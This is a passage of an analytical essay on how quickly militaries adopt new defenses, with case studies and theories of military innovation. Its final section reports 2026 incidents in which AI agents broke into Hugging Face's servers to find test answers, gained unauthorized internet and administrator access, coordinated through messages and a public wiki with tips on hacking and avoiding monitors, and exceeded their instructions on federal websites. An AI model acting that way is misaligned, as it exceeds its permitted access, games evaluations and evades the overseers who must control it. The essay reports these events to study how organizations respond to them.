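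The total number of lives saved is much harder to estimate. The Pentagon's program office once claimed up to 40,000, a figure Tadjdeh repeats in *The MRAP*. *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs* reports that a senior official later conceded this was too high, and that the Pentagon's new figure was more than 2,000 for Afghanistan alone. The first number was never plausible, because casualty records used by the program's main critics imply about 2,500 army deaths from all causes in nearly six years of war in one theater, recognizable as Iraq. To save 40,000 lives, the trucks would have had to prevent about 16 times as many deaths as the army suffered there.

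Those critics were two economists. In a paper that disguised the names of the vehicles, Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, compared deaths in 424 army units over 71 months. Their basic equation, in simplified form, was:

deaths in a unit in a month = a₁ × unarmored Humvees + a₂ × armored Humvees + a₃ × MRAPs + other factors + error

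The effect of replacing an armored Humvee with an MRAP is a₃ − a₂, after accounting for the number of troops and differences between provinces, units and months. In infantry units, replacing unarmored Humvees with armored ones saved lives at a cost of $1.1 million to $24.6 million each, and the economists preferred the lower end. They set a threshold of $7.5 million, a common estimate of what saving a life is worth in public spending. Replacing armored Humvees with MRAPs did not appreciably reduce deaths further. *MRAP Money* (Bertuca, 2012) quotes a magazine article in which the economists wrote that infantry units saved one life for every seven medium vehicles (armored Humvees). At an extra $202,000 per vehicle over three years, that comes to about $1.4 million a life.

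Over three years, an MRAP cost $780,000 and an armored Humvee $345,000, a difference of $435,000. To meet the $7.5 million threshold, every 17 MRAPs had to save one more life than 17 armored Humvees would have. The army had 8,500 MRAPs in the theater at the peak, so they needed to prevent about 490 more deaths in three years, or 14 a month. Total army deaths there averaged 34 a month over the whole period, but casualties had been falling for four months before any MRAPs appear in the data, so 14 a month was a demanding target by then. Rohlfs and Sullivan found suggestive evidence that MRAPs would have been worth the money in a more violent period.

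Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser whose complaints had led to the inspector general's audit, objected that the study ignored the causes of deaths and did not compare how people fared in different vehicles (Gayl, 2013). Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013) replied in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*. They accepted that an MRAP was safer in any given bomb attack, but argued that insurgents might have turned to attacking soldiers on foot, and that troops in safer vehicles might have taken more risks. Their data showed that armored units used tanks less once they had MRAPs. They also admitted that the army's records had missed some early MRAPs, though probably too few to matter.

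Rohlfs and Sullivan were right to count total deaths, but their method could easily have missed a real benefit. Their sample, about a fifth of the army's battalions in the theater, would have suffered roughly seven deaths in an average month across some fifty units. With so few deaths, a modest improvement is hard to distinguish from chance. If insurgents everywhere had planted fewer bombs because the trucks made bombs less useful, the adjustment for each month would have hidden that benefit too. Gates's reply that nobody could calculate the number of lives saved was more persuasive than his claim that it was certainly in the thousands.

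The dispute does not excuse the delay, because the trucks were more useful when more bombs were exploding, and most of them arrived after the worst fighting. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, writes that the delays led to hundreds of American deaths. This is plausible given how well the trucks protected troops in each attack, but he offers no calculation, and the economists' results are a reason for caution about the exact number.

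### Drone defense since 2016

Islamic State fighters were attacking troops in Iraq with small commercial drones by 2016. More than seven years later, in January 2024, a larger drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Aircraft shelters are an old defense, but Russia was still parking bombers in the open in June 2025, more than three years into its large-scale war with Ukraine. Ukraine hit some of them that month with drones launched from trucks near the air bases.

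Drones are harder to defend against than mines because they change so quickly. The main defense is jamming, which cuts the radio link between drone and pilot or blocks satellite navigation. Pilots in Ukraine began steering some drones through long fiber-optic cables, which jammers cannot affect. Other drones carry software that keeps them flying toward a chosen target after they lose contact. Steckler, a former army aviation officer at the research institute GovAI, cites a finding that such navigation aids raise the share of drones reaching their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. If an army buys only jammers, they may therefore be outdated by the time it has enough.

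One defense is the interceptor drone, which flies into an attacking drone or explodes near it. NATO forces demonstrated the American-made AS3 interceptor with live fire in Poland in November 2025, about nine years after the Islamic State's attacks. American companies had also been supplying interceptors for use in Ukraine. But the Pentagon, which had declined an earlier Ukrainian offer, later had to ask Ukraine for help against Iranian drones. Russia had been firing Iranian-designed drones at Ukraine since 2022, so evidence about how to stop them was available well before the United States went to war with Iran in 2026.

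### Ukraine and the United States compared

Most of Steckler's evidence comes from attack and reconnaissance drones, but it is still useful for judging drone defense because interceptors need much the same parts, factories, approvals and trained operators.

| | Ukraine | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and approval | One to two years on average before 2022; later as little as two weeks | The MQ-8C unmanned helicopter first flew in 2013 and won clearance for operations in 2019 |
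| Output | Hundreds of thousands of drones a month | The Replicator program delivered hundreds by August 2025, against a goal of several thousand |
| Price | Most expendable drones cost under $1,000 | The Switchblade, most of Replicator's deliveries, cost roughly $100,000 |
| Training | More than 50,000 pilots trained in 2025 | The army's new course for small drones lasts three weeks and runs six times a year |

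The MQ-8C was far more complicated than a small attack drone, so the first row exaggerates the difference. The Replicator program is a fairer test. The Pentagon began it in 2023 to field thousands of expendable drones within 18 to 24 months. To avoid creating new bureaucracy, the Pentagon gave Replicator no budget of its own, so the program depended on the services' existing money and contracts. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices managed the Switchblade's aircraft and its munition. The program included no new instructions on how units should use the drones.

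Ukraine moved faster largely because it needed drones to survive and could tolerate some failures. A soldier told Steckler that if a system fails, "we simply stop using it." But Ukraine's senior leaders at first resisted both small piloted attack drones and fiber-optic ones, which looked too crude to be serious weapons. Pressure from the front changed their minds, but only after Russia had gained an early advantage.

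Danger explains only part of the difference in speed. Ukrainian manufacturers pay workers roughly a tenth of American wages and use cheap Chinese components. American rules limit Chinese parts in weapons, and Steckler quotes one drone manufacturer's claim that building drones in the United States costs 100 times as much. That figure may not hold for every kind of drone, but even a much smaller gap would limit how many the Pentagon could buy.

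The United States can also move quickly without facing defeat. The small firm SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, and American forces used it in combat less than a year later. Like the MRAP, it was a known design with an urgent buyer. Both cases suggest that strong support from senior leaders can speed up a single purchase considerably, though they offer less evidence about changing a whole force.

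### Eight barriers to military AI

Steckler published his study in August 2026 to explain why the American military adopts AI slowly. He used autonomous drones as his main example and drew on interviews and his own service. He concluded that total war with an equally powerful enemy would reduce most barriers to adoption, but not all.

| Barrier | Evidence from drones and related systems | Expected effect of total war |
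|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection software performs about 30 percent worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | The army kept pairing Apache helicopters with an aging drone until 2025 | Resistance at first, then rapid change |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator depended on existing service contracts | Much faster decisions |
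| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly blocked the air force from retiring the Global Hawk drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial limits | American producers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | More output, but critical shortages would continue |
| Testing | The MQ-8C needed six years of development and checks | Faster, with a minimum standard still in place |
| Integration into units | A warship captain postponed an AI update during fighting near Yemen | Still slow, because units need training and new procedures |
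| Human oversight | Clearance to fire took from five minutes to an hour in past wars | Faster, but commanders would keep control |

Apache units gained little from working with the Shadow, a surveillance drone that was slow to launch and could not fly in some weather that the helicopters could handle. Some units left it behind when they deployed. Yet the army continued the program for more than a decade and rewarded units that supported it. Steckler's squadron was recognized as the top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the program. The army would probably have ended the program sooner if crews had faced a capable enemy, because the danger would have given them a strong reason to complain and made commanders more likely to listen.

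Steckler's comparison with Ukraine understates the case for an industrial limit. Ukraine expanded production while it could still buy Chinese parts. In a war with China, the United States would lose that supply just as it needed far more drones. Congress could release money within days, but no emergency law could quickly create mineral mines, battery plants and factories for the simpler chips that drones use in large numbers.

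Steckler's forecast about politics and bureaucracy is less certain. The United States set up its War Production Board within weeks of Pearl Harbor, but a new board is only a start, and he warns that partisan conflict could return if the war dragged on. The country had also been preparing for two years before it entered the Second World War. Even so, it rushed the B-29 bomber into service and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Steckler therefore opposes the Pentagon's decision in May 2025 to cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent. He wants quick field trials for cheap drones and stricter tests for systems whose failure could kill their users.

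Ukraine's F-16 fighters show how long training can take even when survival is at stake. The F-16 had been in service for more than forty years when the United States agreed in May 2023 to send it to Ukraine. Experienced Ukrainian pilots soon began to train, and the first aircraft arrived in August 2024. Ukraine needed several more months, and suffered crashes linked to pilot error, before it could use the jets consistently.

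## Whether danger makes military organizations change faster

Scholars have disagreed since the early 1980s about how much danger speeds up change in military organizations. Some think it brings in outsiders who force change, while others think it makes officers cling to what they already do. Ukraine approved new drones much faster once its survival was at stake, but its F-16 pilots still needed months of practice.

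### Politicians, promotions and measures

In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen compares France, Britain and Germany between the world wars and argues that danger speeds up military change by leading politicians to intervene. In his account, armed forces left to themselves rarely change their doctrine, because change threatens careers and disrupts routines. When a foreign threat grows, civilian leaders start to examine plans they normally leave to officers, and they impose changes, often on the advice of military dissenters. Posen's best-known example is British air defense, where ministers in 1937 made the air force give fighters priority over bombers.

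Stephen Rosen (1991), in *Winning the Next War*, answers that the air force had already built the organization that made radar useful. The Biggin Hill trials and Ashmore's system of 1918 support this claim, although neither explains why Britain had enough fighters in 1940. Rosen argues that civilians can protect a change or speed it up, but they do not decide who becomes a general. When President Kennedy pressed the US Army to prepare for guerrilla wars, the army complied on paper but changed little, partly because such work did not help an officer's career.

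War gives an organization plenty of feedback, but Rosen thinks this helps only if the organization measures the right thing. British generals in the First World War were slow to see the value of the tank while they judged attacks by how far the front line moved. The tank looked much better once they considered how many men they lost in an attack. Rosen also distinguishes reform, which means doing an accepted job better, from innovation, which changes how a main branch of the force fights. By his reasoning, danger should speed up reforms more than innovations, because an innovating organization must first work out what counts as success.

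The Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko disputes this pessimism about wartime innovation in Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026). In February 2024, two years into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. Zhuiko argues that this meets Rosen's definition of a major innovation, and that many of the ideas came from small units and volunteers. He credits the threat to Ukraine's survival, along with cheap commercial technology and constant battlefield feedback. Ukraine is a strong counterexample, though it had been fighting since 2014. But its speed also supports Rosen's point about measurement, because drone crews can often see on video whether an attack has worked, while a naval staff may need months of shipping records to judge a convoy system.

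Militaries can also adopt a technology quickly but reach the last stage, competent use, much later. In *AI on the Frontline*, Kreps (2025) reports that India deployed an air-defense network called Akashteer in 2024 before it had fully written the procedures. Ukrainian soldiers coordinated operations on messaging apps because the apps were convenient. In September 2024 the government banned one of them, Telegram, from official devices, warning that Russia could use it to track troop movements.

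Cohen and Gooch stress poor organization in their account of the American coast in 1942, and they offer a general theory in the same book. They trace military disasters to an organization's failure to learn from available experience, anticipate a foreseeable danger, or adapt to an unexpected one. The American coast is their example of a failure to learn. Israel failed to anticipate the Egyptian and Syrian attack of 1973, and the British at Gallipoli in 1915 failed to adapt after landing at Suvla Bay. France failed at all three in 1940. The theory is useful for diagnosis because it directs attention to the organization and not just its commander. But almost any military disaster will fit at least one category, so the theory gives little help in predicting whether danger will make a particular organization change faster.

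Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that how soon a country adopts a new way of fighting depends on how much money it costs and how much the organization has to change. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both, so few navies have mastered them. His theory compares countries, but it also suggests that danger can speed up spending within a country more than it speeds up organizational change. A frightened government can raise a budget in weeks, but new habits, careers and training take much longer. This fits the mine-resistant trucks, whose production rose quickly once the Pentagon made them a priority, and American naval radar, which ships had long before their crews could use it well at night.

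### Threat rigidity

Danger may also slow change. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton proposed that individuals, groups and organizations under threat use a narrower range of information and concentrate control in fewer hands, and that both effects push them toward the response they know best. This hypothesis is called threat rigidity.

Staw and colleagues predicted that a threatened group becomes more united if it blames an outside enemy and expects to win, but that it becomes less united if it blames its own failings or expects to lose. In the latter case, its leaders lose influence and dissent appears. The researchers also thought rigidity was not always harmful, because a familiar response is often right when conditions have changed only slightly, though it makes matters worse when past experience no longer applies.

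Both predictions seem to fit the Admiralty in 1917. In February and March it relied on patrols and asked for more patrol craft. By late April Jellicoe was warning of starvation, officers were reportedly taking their complaints to the prime minister, and Duff had abandoned the official view of convoys. But a hypothesis that allows for both behaviors is easy to fit to events after they happen. A proper test would need separate evidence of what the officers expected, such as private letters written before they changed their policy.

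The original paper only reviewed existing research. Much of its evidence about individuals came from experiments in the 1940s and 1950s, and the studies did not all define threat the same way. Later researchers tested parts of the hypothesis directly. Griffin, Tesluk and Jacobs (1995), in *Bargaining cycles and work-related attitudes*, surveyed unionized teachers and found that their attitudes toward bargaining were more alike in years when their school districts were negotiating contracts. This fits the prediction that groups under threat become more uniform. However, a pay dispute is a mild threat, and people who share an attitude can still change their methods.

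*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* examined threat rigidity together with prospect theory, which predicts that people who expect to lose become more willing to take risks. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, but opportunities did not. Duff told Lloyd George that heavy losses had made convoys worth the risk, which sounds more like prospect theory than threat rigidity.

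After four decades of research on threat rigidity, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, still asked for clearer evidence about which kinds of threat produce rigid responses. They also found that many researchers who use the theory have strayed from its assumptions. It is reasonable to suspect that danger makes a wartime staff rigid, but nobody has shown that this is its usual effect.

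### Changes that weaken a force

An organization under pressure may also change quickly and choose badly. In *Dangerous Changes*, Kendrick Kuo argues that innovation is most likely to harm a force whose commitments have outgrown its resources. Its leaders hope that a new capability will close the gap, and cut older ones to pay for it before they have clear evidence that it works.

Between the world wars, the British army built armored brigades almost entirely out of tanks and expected them to fight with little help from infantry and artillery. The Germans combined all three, and the British suffered in North Africa in 1941 and 1942 because they had not.

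Kuo's theory supports testing an idea before reorganizing a whole force around it, but gives little reason to refuse a trial. An opponent of convoys could have made the same argument in 1917, since convoys were untried on the ocean and would take escorts from other duties. But a trial would have risked a dozen or so merchant ships and tied up a few destroyers for a couple of weeks, and it would have been easier to reverse than rebuilding an army's brigades around an untested idea.

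### Gas protection in 1915

The British army gave its soldiers gas protection much faster than the Admiralty introduced convoys, although the army had failed to anticipate the German gas attack near Ypres, Belgium. On the evening of 22 April 1915, German troops there released chlorine against French colonial and Canadian troops, who had no masks. German prisoners had warned that their army was experimenting with gas, and some German units had already received respirators, but British intelligence did not follow up the warnings (Western Front Association's *Apparatus Of Gas Warfare*).

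| Date (1915) | Days since the first attack | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | 2 | Canadians hold wet cloths over their faces |
| By 1 May | 9 | Thousands of home-made pads reach the troops |
| 3 May | 11 | The army issues 30,000 cotton pads soaked in sodium bicarbonate |
| By 6 May | 14 | The army has sent out a million respirators and is adding a better type |
| By 6 June | 45 | All British soldiers on the Western Front have a "Hypo" helmet |
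| July | 70 to 100 | The P helmet, which also protects against phosgene, appears |

The Germans attacked the Canadians with gas on 24 April and the British on 2 and 5 May. The Canadian Encyclopedia's article on the helmet mentions the 30,000 pads and the cloths that soldiers soaked in water or urine. The Australian War Memorial describes the home-made pads as cotton wool or lint in muslin or flannelette.

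Harold Tennant, a junior war minister, gave the figure of a million. He told the House of Commons on 6 May 1915 that the Admiralty had supplied these respirators and that they had proved less effective than the army wanted (Hansard, *HC Deb 06 May 1915 vol 71 cc1272-3*, 1915). His figure need not conflict with the 30,000, because he was counting respirators sent out, while the smaller number covers one type of pad issued on one day.

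The better type of mask was a pad of cotton waste, held in place by a black veil and soaked in chemicals that neutralize chlorine, including sodium thiosulfate, the "hypo" that photographers already used to fix pictures. Captain Cluny Macpherson, a medical officer from Newfoundland, put the chemicals into a fabric hood with a window, and manufacturers made about 2.5 million of these hoods.

Soldiers disliked the helmet, which was hot and hard to put on, and they could barely aim a rifle while wearing it. The helmet also had no valve, so exhaled carbon dioxide collected in the folds (Australian War Memorial's *'Hypo' helmet respirator*). The army kept improving its masks. The P helmet had a valve for breathing out and appeared about five months before Germany first used phosgene against British troops, on 19 December. The much better small box respirator followed in late 1916.

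Several conditions made this speed possible. Everyone could see the cloud and knew what had injured the men. The masks were made with cotton and common chemicals. No branch of the army had a rival defense of its own, and a soldier in a mask did the same job as before. Experts also agreed on the remedy. In June a medical weekly remarked that newspapers had printed many suggestions, but little of value beyond the original idea of a chemically treated respirator (The Hospital's *Hospital and Institutional News* (1915)).

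The army could also recover easily from mistakes. It could issue a million unsatisfactory respirators, find out what was wrong and replace them within weeks, whereas the Admiralty believed that a mistake with convoys might sink twenty ships at once.

The gas case alone cannot show which condition mattered most, because all of them were present at once. Dimming the lights on the American coast in 1942 was also cheap and required no new doctrine, and the sinkings were just as obvious, yet the army took fifteen weeks to order it. Coastal towns and businesses wanted to keep their lights on. Mine-resistant trucks had an obvious purpose but competed with armored Humvees, and convoys competed with patrols for destroyers. Most of the long delays involved a rival use for the same resources, so the absence of one probably helped the gas mask more than the other conditions did. British fighter pilots'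 lack of dinghies in 1940 is an exception, since dinghies were cheap and had no obvious rival.

### The cases compared

Dates in the table are for the specific measure named. For example, the Oahu row covers a round-the-clock warning center, because the army had accepted radar itself years earlier.

| Case | Threat at the time | Evidence exists | Leaders accept it | Leaders order it | General use | Competent use |
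|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas protection, Britain | Heavy local casualties | Before 22 April 1915 | By 24 April 1915 | From 24 April 1915 | 6 June 1915 | No clear date |
| Ocean convoys, Britain | Defeat within months | 31 January 1917 | 26–27 April 1917 | 27 April 1917 | End of September 1917 | November 1917 |
| Air defense by day, Britain | Distant in 1935, extreme in 1940 | February 1935 | Autumn 1935 | About the end of 1935 | August 1939 | July 1940 |
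| Warning center, Oahu | War likely, attack there not expected | Summer 1940 | 7 December 1941 | 7 December 1941 | December 1941 | No clear date |
| Coastal convoys, United States | Grave for Allied shipping | Before December 1941 | 12 February 1942 | 2 April 1942 | July 1942 | September 1942 |
| Mid-Atlantic air cover | Grave for British imports | By 1 September 1942 | November 1942 | 12 November 1942 | 10 May 1943 | May 1943 |
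| Ships' information centers, United States | Heavy losses in one theater | November 1942 | November 1942 | November 1942 | During 1943 | November 1943 |
| Window (chaff), Britain | Heavy losses of bomber crews | By mid-1942 | By mid-1942 | July 1943 | 24 July 1943 | July 1943 |
| Proximity fuzes for field artillery | Moderate, with the Allies advancing | January 1943 | 1943 | December 1944 | From late December 1944 | No clear date |
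| Mine-resistant trucks, United States | Deadly to troops, not to the country | June 1994 | Second half of 2006 | May 2007 | May–November 2008 | No clear date |
| Drone defense, United States | Deadly to some troops | 2022 or later | No clear date | No clear date | No clear date | No clear date |

In all three shipping cases, orders to protect ships came within 10 to 12 weeks, counting from good evidence in the two British cases and from the first sinking in the American one. General use took another 13 to 26 weeks. For mine-resistant trucks, more than two years passed between Hejlik's request and the bulk order, and general use took another 12 to 18 months.

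The extra months after the order arose because manufacturers had to build the trucks, while the navies and air forces already had many of their ships and aircraft. But production cannot explain the two years before the order. A serious threat to the country probably makes leaders decide faster, although these few cases differ in many other ways.

The timing of decisions within each case is better evidence. Duff changed his mind in the worst month of the submarine campaign, and Churchill changed his within two weeks of seeing the shipping losses for October 1942. Admiral Andrews, by contrast, asked to postpone the American coastal convoys after losses there had fallen. All three men seem to have responded to the latest losses. The Admiralty had let losses rise for three months, so danger had to become extreme before it had much effect.

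| Case | Binding constraint | Who resisted | What ended the delay | Theory it supports best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas protection | Making enough good masks | No one important | Mass production | Horowitz |
| Ocean convoys, 1917 | Officers' beliefs, then escorts | Naval staff and merchant captains | April losses and the coal-trade results | Rosen |
| British air defense | Construction and practice | Advocates of bombing | Years of peacetime work | Rosen on its origins, Posen on fighters |
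| Oahu | Authority and trained staff | Army headquarters and the Signal Corps | The attack | Cohen and Gooch |
| American coastal convoys | Escorts assigned elsewhere and a high minimum standard | King and the district officers | An approved plan and borrowed escorts | Cohen and Gooch |
| Mid-Atlantic air cover | Aircraft assigned to other missions | Air Staff and Joubert | October losses, then political pressure | Rosen, with some support for Posen |
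| Information centers | Training and layout | No one important | Costly night battles and Nimitz's order | Horowitz |
| Window | Secrecy | Air Ministry | A weaker German bomber force | None |
| Proximity fuzes | Secrecy | Combined Chiefs of Staff | The end of the ban | None |
| Mine-resistant trucks | No office took the next step | Officials and generals satisfied with Humvees | A second request, then Gates | Posen |
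| Drone defense | Parts, cost and approvals | Defenders of existing programs | Not yet over | Horowitz |

Rosen's theory explains the shipping cases best. Joubert valued his aircraft mainly for hunting submarines, while Blackett counted merchant ships saved, which favored flights near convoys. Where the aircraft should go therefore depended largely on the measure chosen. Naval officers who preferred patrols to escorts made a similar mistake, because the purpose was to bring ships in safely.

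Gates's case supports Posen most clearly, because Gates made the trucks a priority after the request had got lost in the military's own process. Churchill's case fits Posen's theory less well. He was the civilian in charge, but he supported the bombers for most of 1942, and danger helped only when it changed his mind. None of the theories explains Window or the proximity fuze, because the leaders in both cases knew that the device worked and had a reason to wait.

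### Which cases people remember

Most of these cases are in the table because something went wrong. When a navy adopts a good defense in its first month at war, critics have little to write about, and after a few years the defense looks like ordinary good sense. Historians usually write a sentence about Britain's decision to begin convoys at once in 1939 but whole chapters about the delay of 1917.

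This can greatly distort the record. Suppose armed forces face 100 proven defenses and adopt 80 promptly and 20 late. Historians write about 18 of the late adoptions but only 8 of the prompt ones. A reader of all 26 histories would conclude that armed forces adopt defenses late 69 percent of the time, when the true figure is 20 percent. The table can therefore help explain why some defenses came late, but it cannot show how often armed forces delay.

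Theories of military innovation are often based on successful cases. In *Predicting Military Innovation* (1999), Isaacson, Layne and Arquilla propose that serious threats give a country a reason to innovate, and that social cohesion, senior officers who champion new ideas and careers open to reformers help it succeed. They tested this on three cases, all successes, and acknowledge that more are needed. If many threatened and cohesive countries failed to innovate, a study of successes would miss them. Rosen looked for harmful innovations in the American military and found no clear examples.

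The US Army of the 1950s seems to have made a change it should have resisted. It reorganized each division into five "battle groups" for a war with tactical nuclear weapons. Plummer (2025), in *The Case for Caution*, writes that the groups were too small for prolonged fighting and that the army had sacrificed basic fighting ability. He also cites Future Combat Systems, a program of the early 2000s for partly unmanned formations, which the army canceled after spending tens of billions of dollars. Officers who resisted these changes would have been right, but few histories praise them.

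Wartime staffs also receive many proposals that do not work. Suppose a board considers 200 proposals, of which 10 are useful. If it immediately approves every one with a persuasive advocate, it might adopt 8 of the useful ones and 38 of the useless ones. A short trial would remove most of the 38, but it would also delay the 8. Years later that delay may look foolish because people have forgotten the proposals that did not work. The board's skepticism is reasonable as long as it leads to a trial.

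The Holland convoys now look like the evidence that mattered in January 1917 partly because historians know that ocean convoys later worked. An officer at the time also had contrary reports and opinions in front of him, so January may be too early to count as the date when convoys were proven.

A fair sample would include every protective measure proposed to a navy's or army's technical committees over several years, in peace and war, whether or not it was adopted. It would need to cover countries that lost as well as countries that won. Military experts who did not know what happened next would judge the evidence available at the time, and other researchers would date the five stages.

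The researchers could then compare the chance of adoption in dangerous and quiet months. Suppose organizations adopted 10 percent of the well-supported measures not yet in use in each month of heavy losses, but 4 percent in each quiet month. If those rates stayed constant, the average wait would be 10 months under heavy losses and 25 months in quiet times. The study would have to include measures still unadopted when the records end, because leaving them out would make organizations look faster than they were. It would also need to account for each measure's cost and how much organizational change it required, since an army in danger may simply start with the easiest measures.

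## How quickly AI laboratories and governments acted after the incidents of 2026

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, repeatedly entered computer systems without authorization. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Both companies later published accounts with enough dates to show how quickly they responded.

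The comparison with war is loose, because neither company was fighting for survival and much of the harm fell on other organizations. The agents were mostly trying to get better results on tests and training tasks, so they were at most a mild case of rogue AI. But like the Admiralty in early 1917, both companies faced an unfamiliar danger and already had some of the safeguards against it.

### OpenAI's warnings before the attack

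The worst known incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the company's systems to look for the answers. They ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test to measure the models' full abilities.

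| Date (2026) | Event | Days since 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents exploit a flaw to reach the internet; a team notices disallowed access around this time | 0 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, but the test continues | 32 |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline | 40 |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | 42 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 46–48 |
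| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins containment | 55 |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops training and running the main model involved | 60 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 84 |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run | 94 |
| 20 September | A research model gains limited internet access | 117 |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second pause | 122 |
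| 1 October | Training resumes without internet access | 128 |

OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack. The team that noticed the internet access in May also saw agents leaving messages for one another. After the alarm of 27 June, responders traced the activity to a run of the same cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. It resumed the tests two days later, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

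OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the agents' messages were. The delay looks like a case of ignorance because giving them more information would have ended it soonest, though some of OpenAI's own staff already had that information. Similarly, the warnings on Oahu in 1941 had reached different services.

Outsiders had also seen signs of trouble. Fortune (2026) reported that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits on a public wiki to exchange tips on cheating, hacking and avoiding human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, one agent pointed the others to a backup. The moderators could not see what was happening inside OpenAI.

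Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alarm on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

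Outsiders have checked little of OpenAI's account of May and June. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), which excluded the decision of 27 June. OpenAI's account is probably honest about the main events, since it is unflattering, but it does not explain why the staff on call let the run continue. METR has since called for independent investigations in which researchers could interview staff and read complete transcripts, according to The Decoder.

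### Two pauses at OpenAI

OpenAI acted quickly once it realized that its agents were responsible. On 20 July it blocked the cybersecurity test and, at first, cut off all outbound network access from the affected research environment. Three days later staff reported that they had shut down everything using the family of models involved, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version.

The training pause is harder to date. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI did not say when the pause began, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, puts it in July. The time between the attack and 18 August is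 therefore how long OpenAI took to announce the pause, not how long it took to begin it.

The pause was also partial, since smaller training runs and work on customer products continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help. The attack alone might not have led to such a long pause.

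OpenAI still accepted substantial delays and computing demands. It kept its largest planned run on hold after the two weeks ended, and it estimated that the new monitoring would increase the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20 percent. On 28 August it restarted a large run under new security requirements but still held back some smaller experiments, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

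Another failure occurred on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, when a research model exploited a configuration error and briefly gained limited internet access. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* gives this date, while NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably because a digit is missing. OpenAI had warned in its August report, 25 days before the incident, that agents might find and abuse a single configuration error even in an otherwise perfect system, but it had not yet removed the danger.

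Condon connects the second pause with other incidents. A few hours before announcing it on 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that agents searching federal websites that summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The commission said the agents had accessed no nonpublic information. The harm from these incidents seems to have been small, but OpenAI took weeks or months to disclose them.

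The second pause was shorter, and training resumed six days after the announcement. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defenses and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. It now considers that "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access" (quoted in The Hans India).

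The full extent of the problem is still unknown. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). It was also reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and expected that the review could take months. The attack on Hugging Face was the most severe incident it had found so far, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026).

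### Anthropic's discovery after OpenAI's

Anthropic noticed its own incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. It began reviewing its test transcripts two days later, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The office of US Representative Casar wrote in a letter that the earliest incident had occurred in April and gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

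The tests had taken place in another company's environment, which was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had relied largely on a single layer of defense, the correct setup of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic does not say when these pauses began, but both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed by the end of August.

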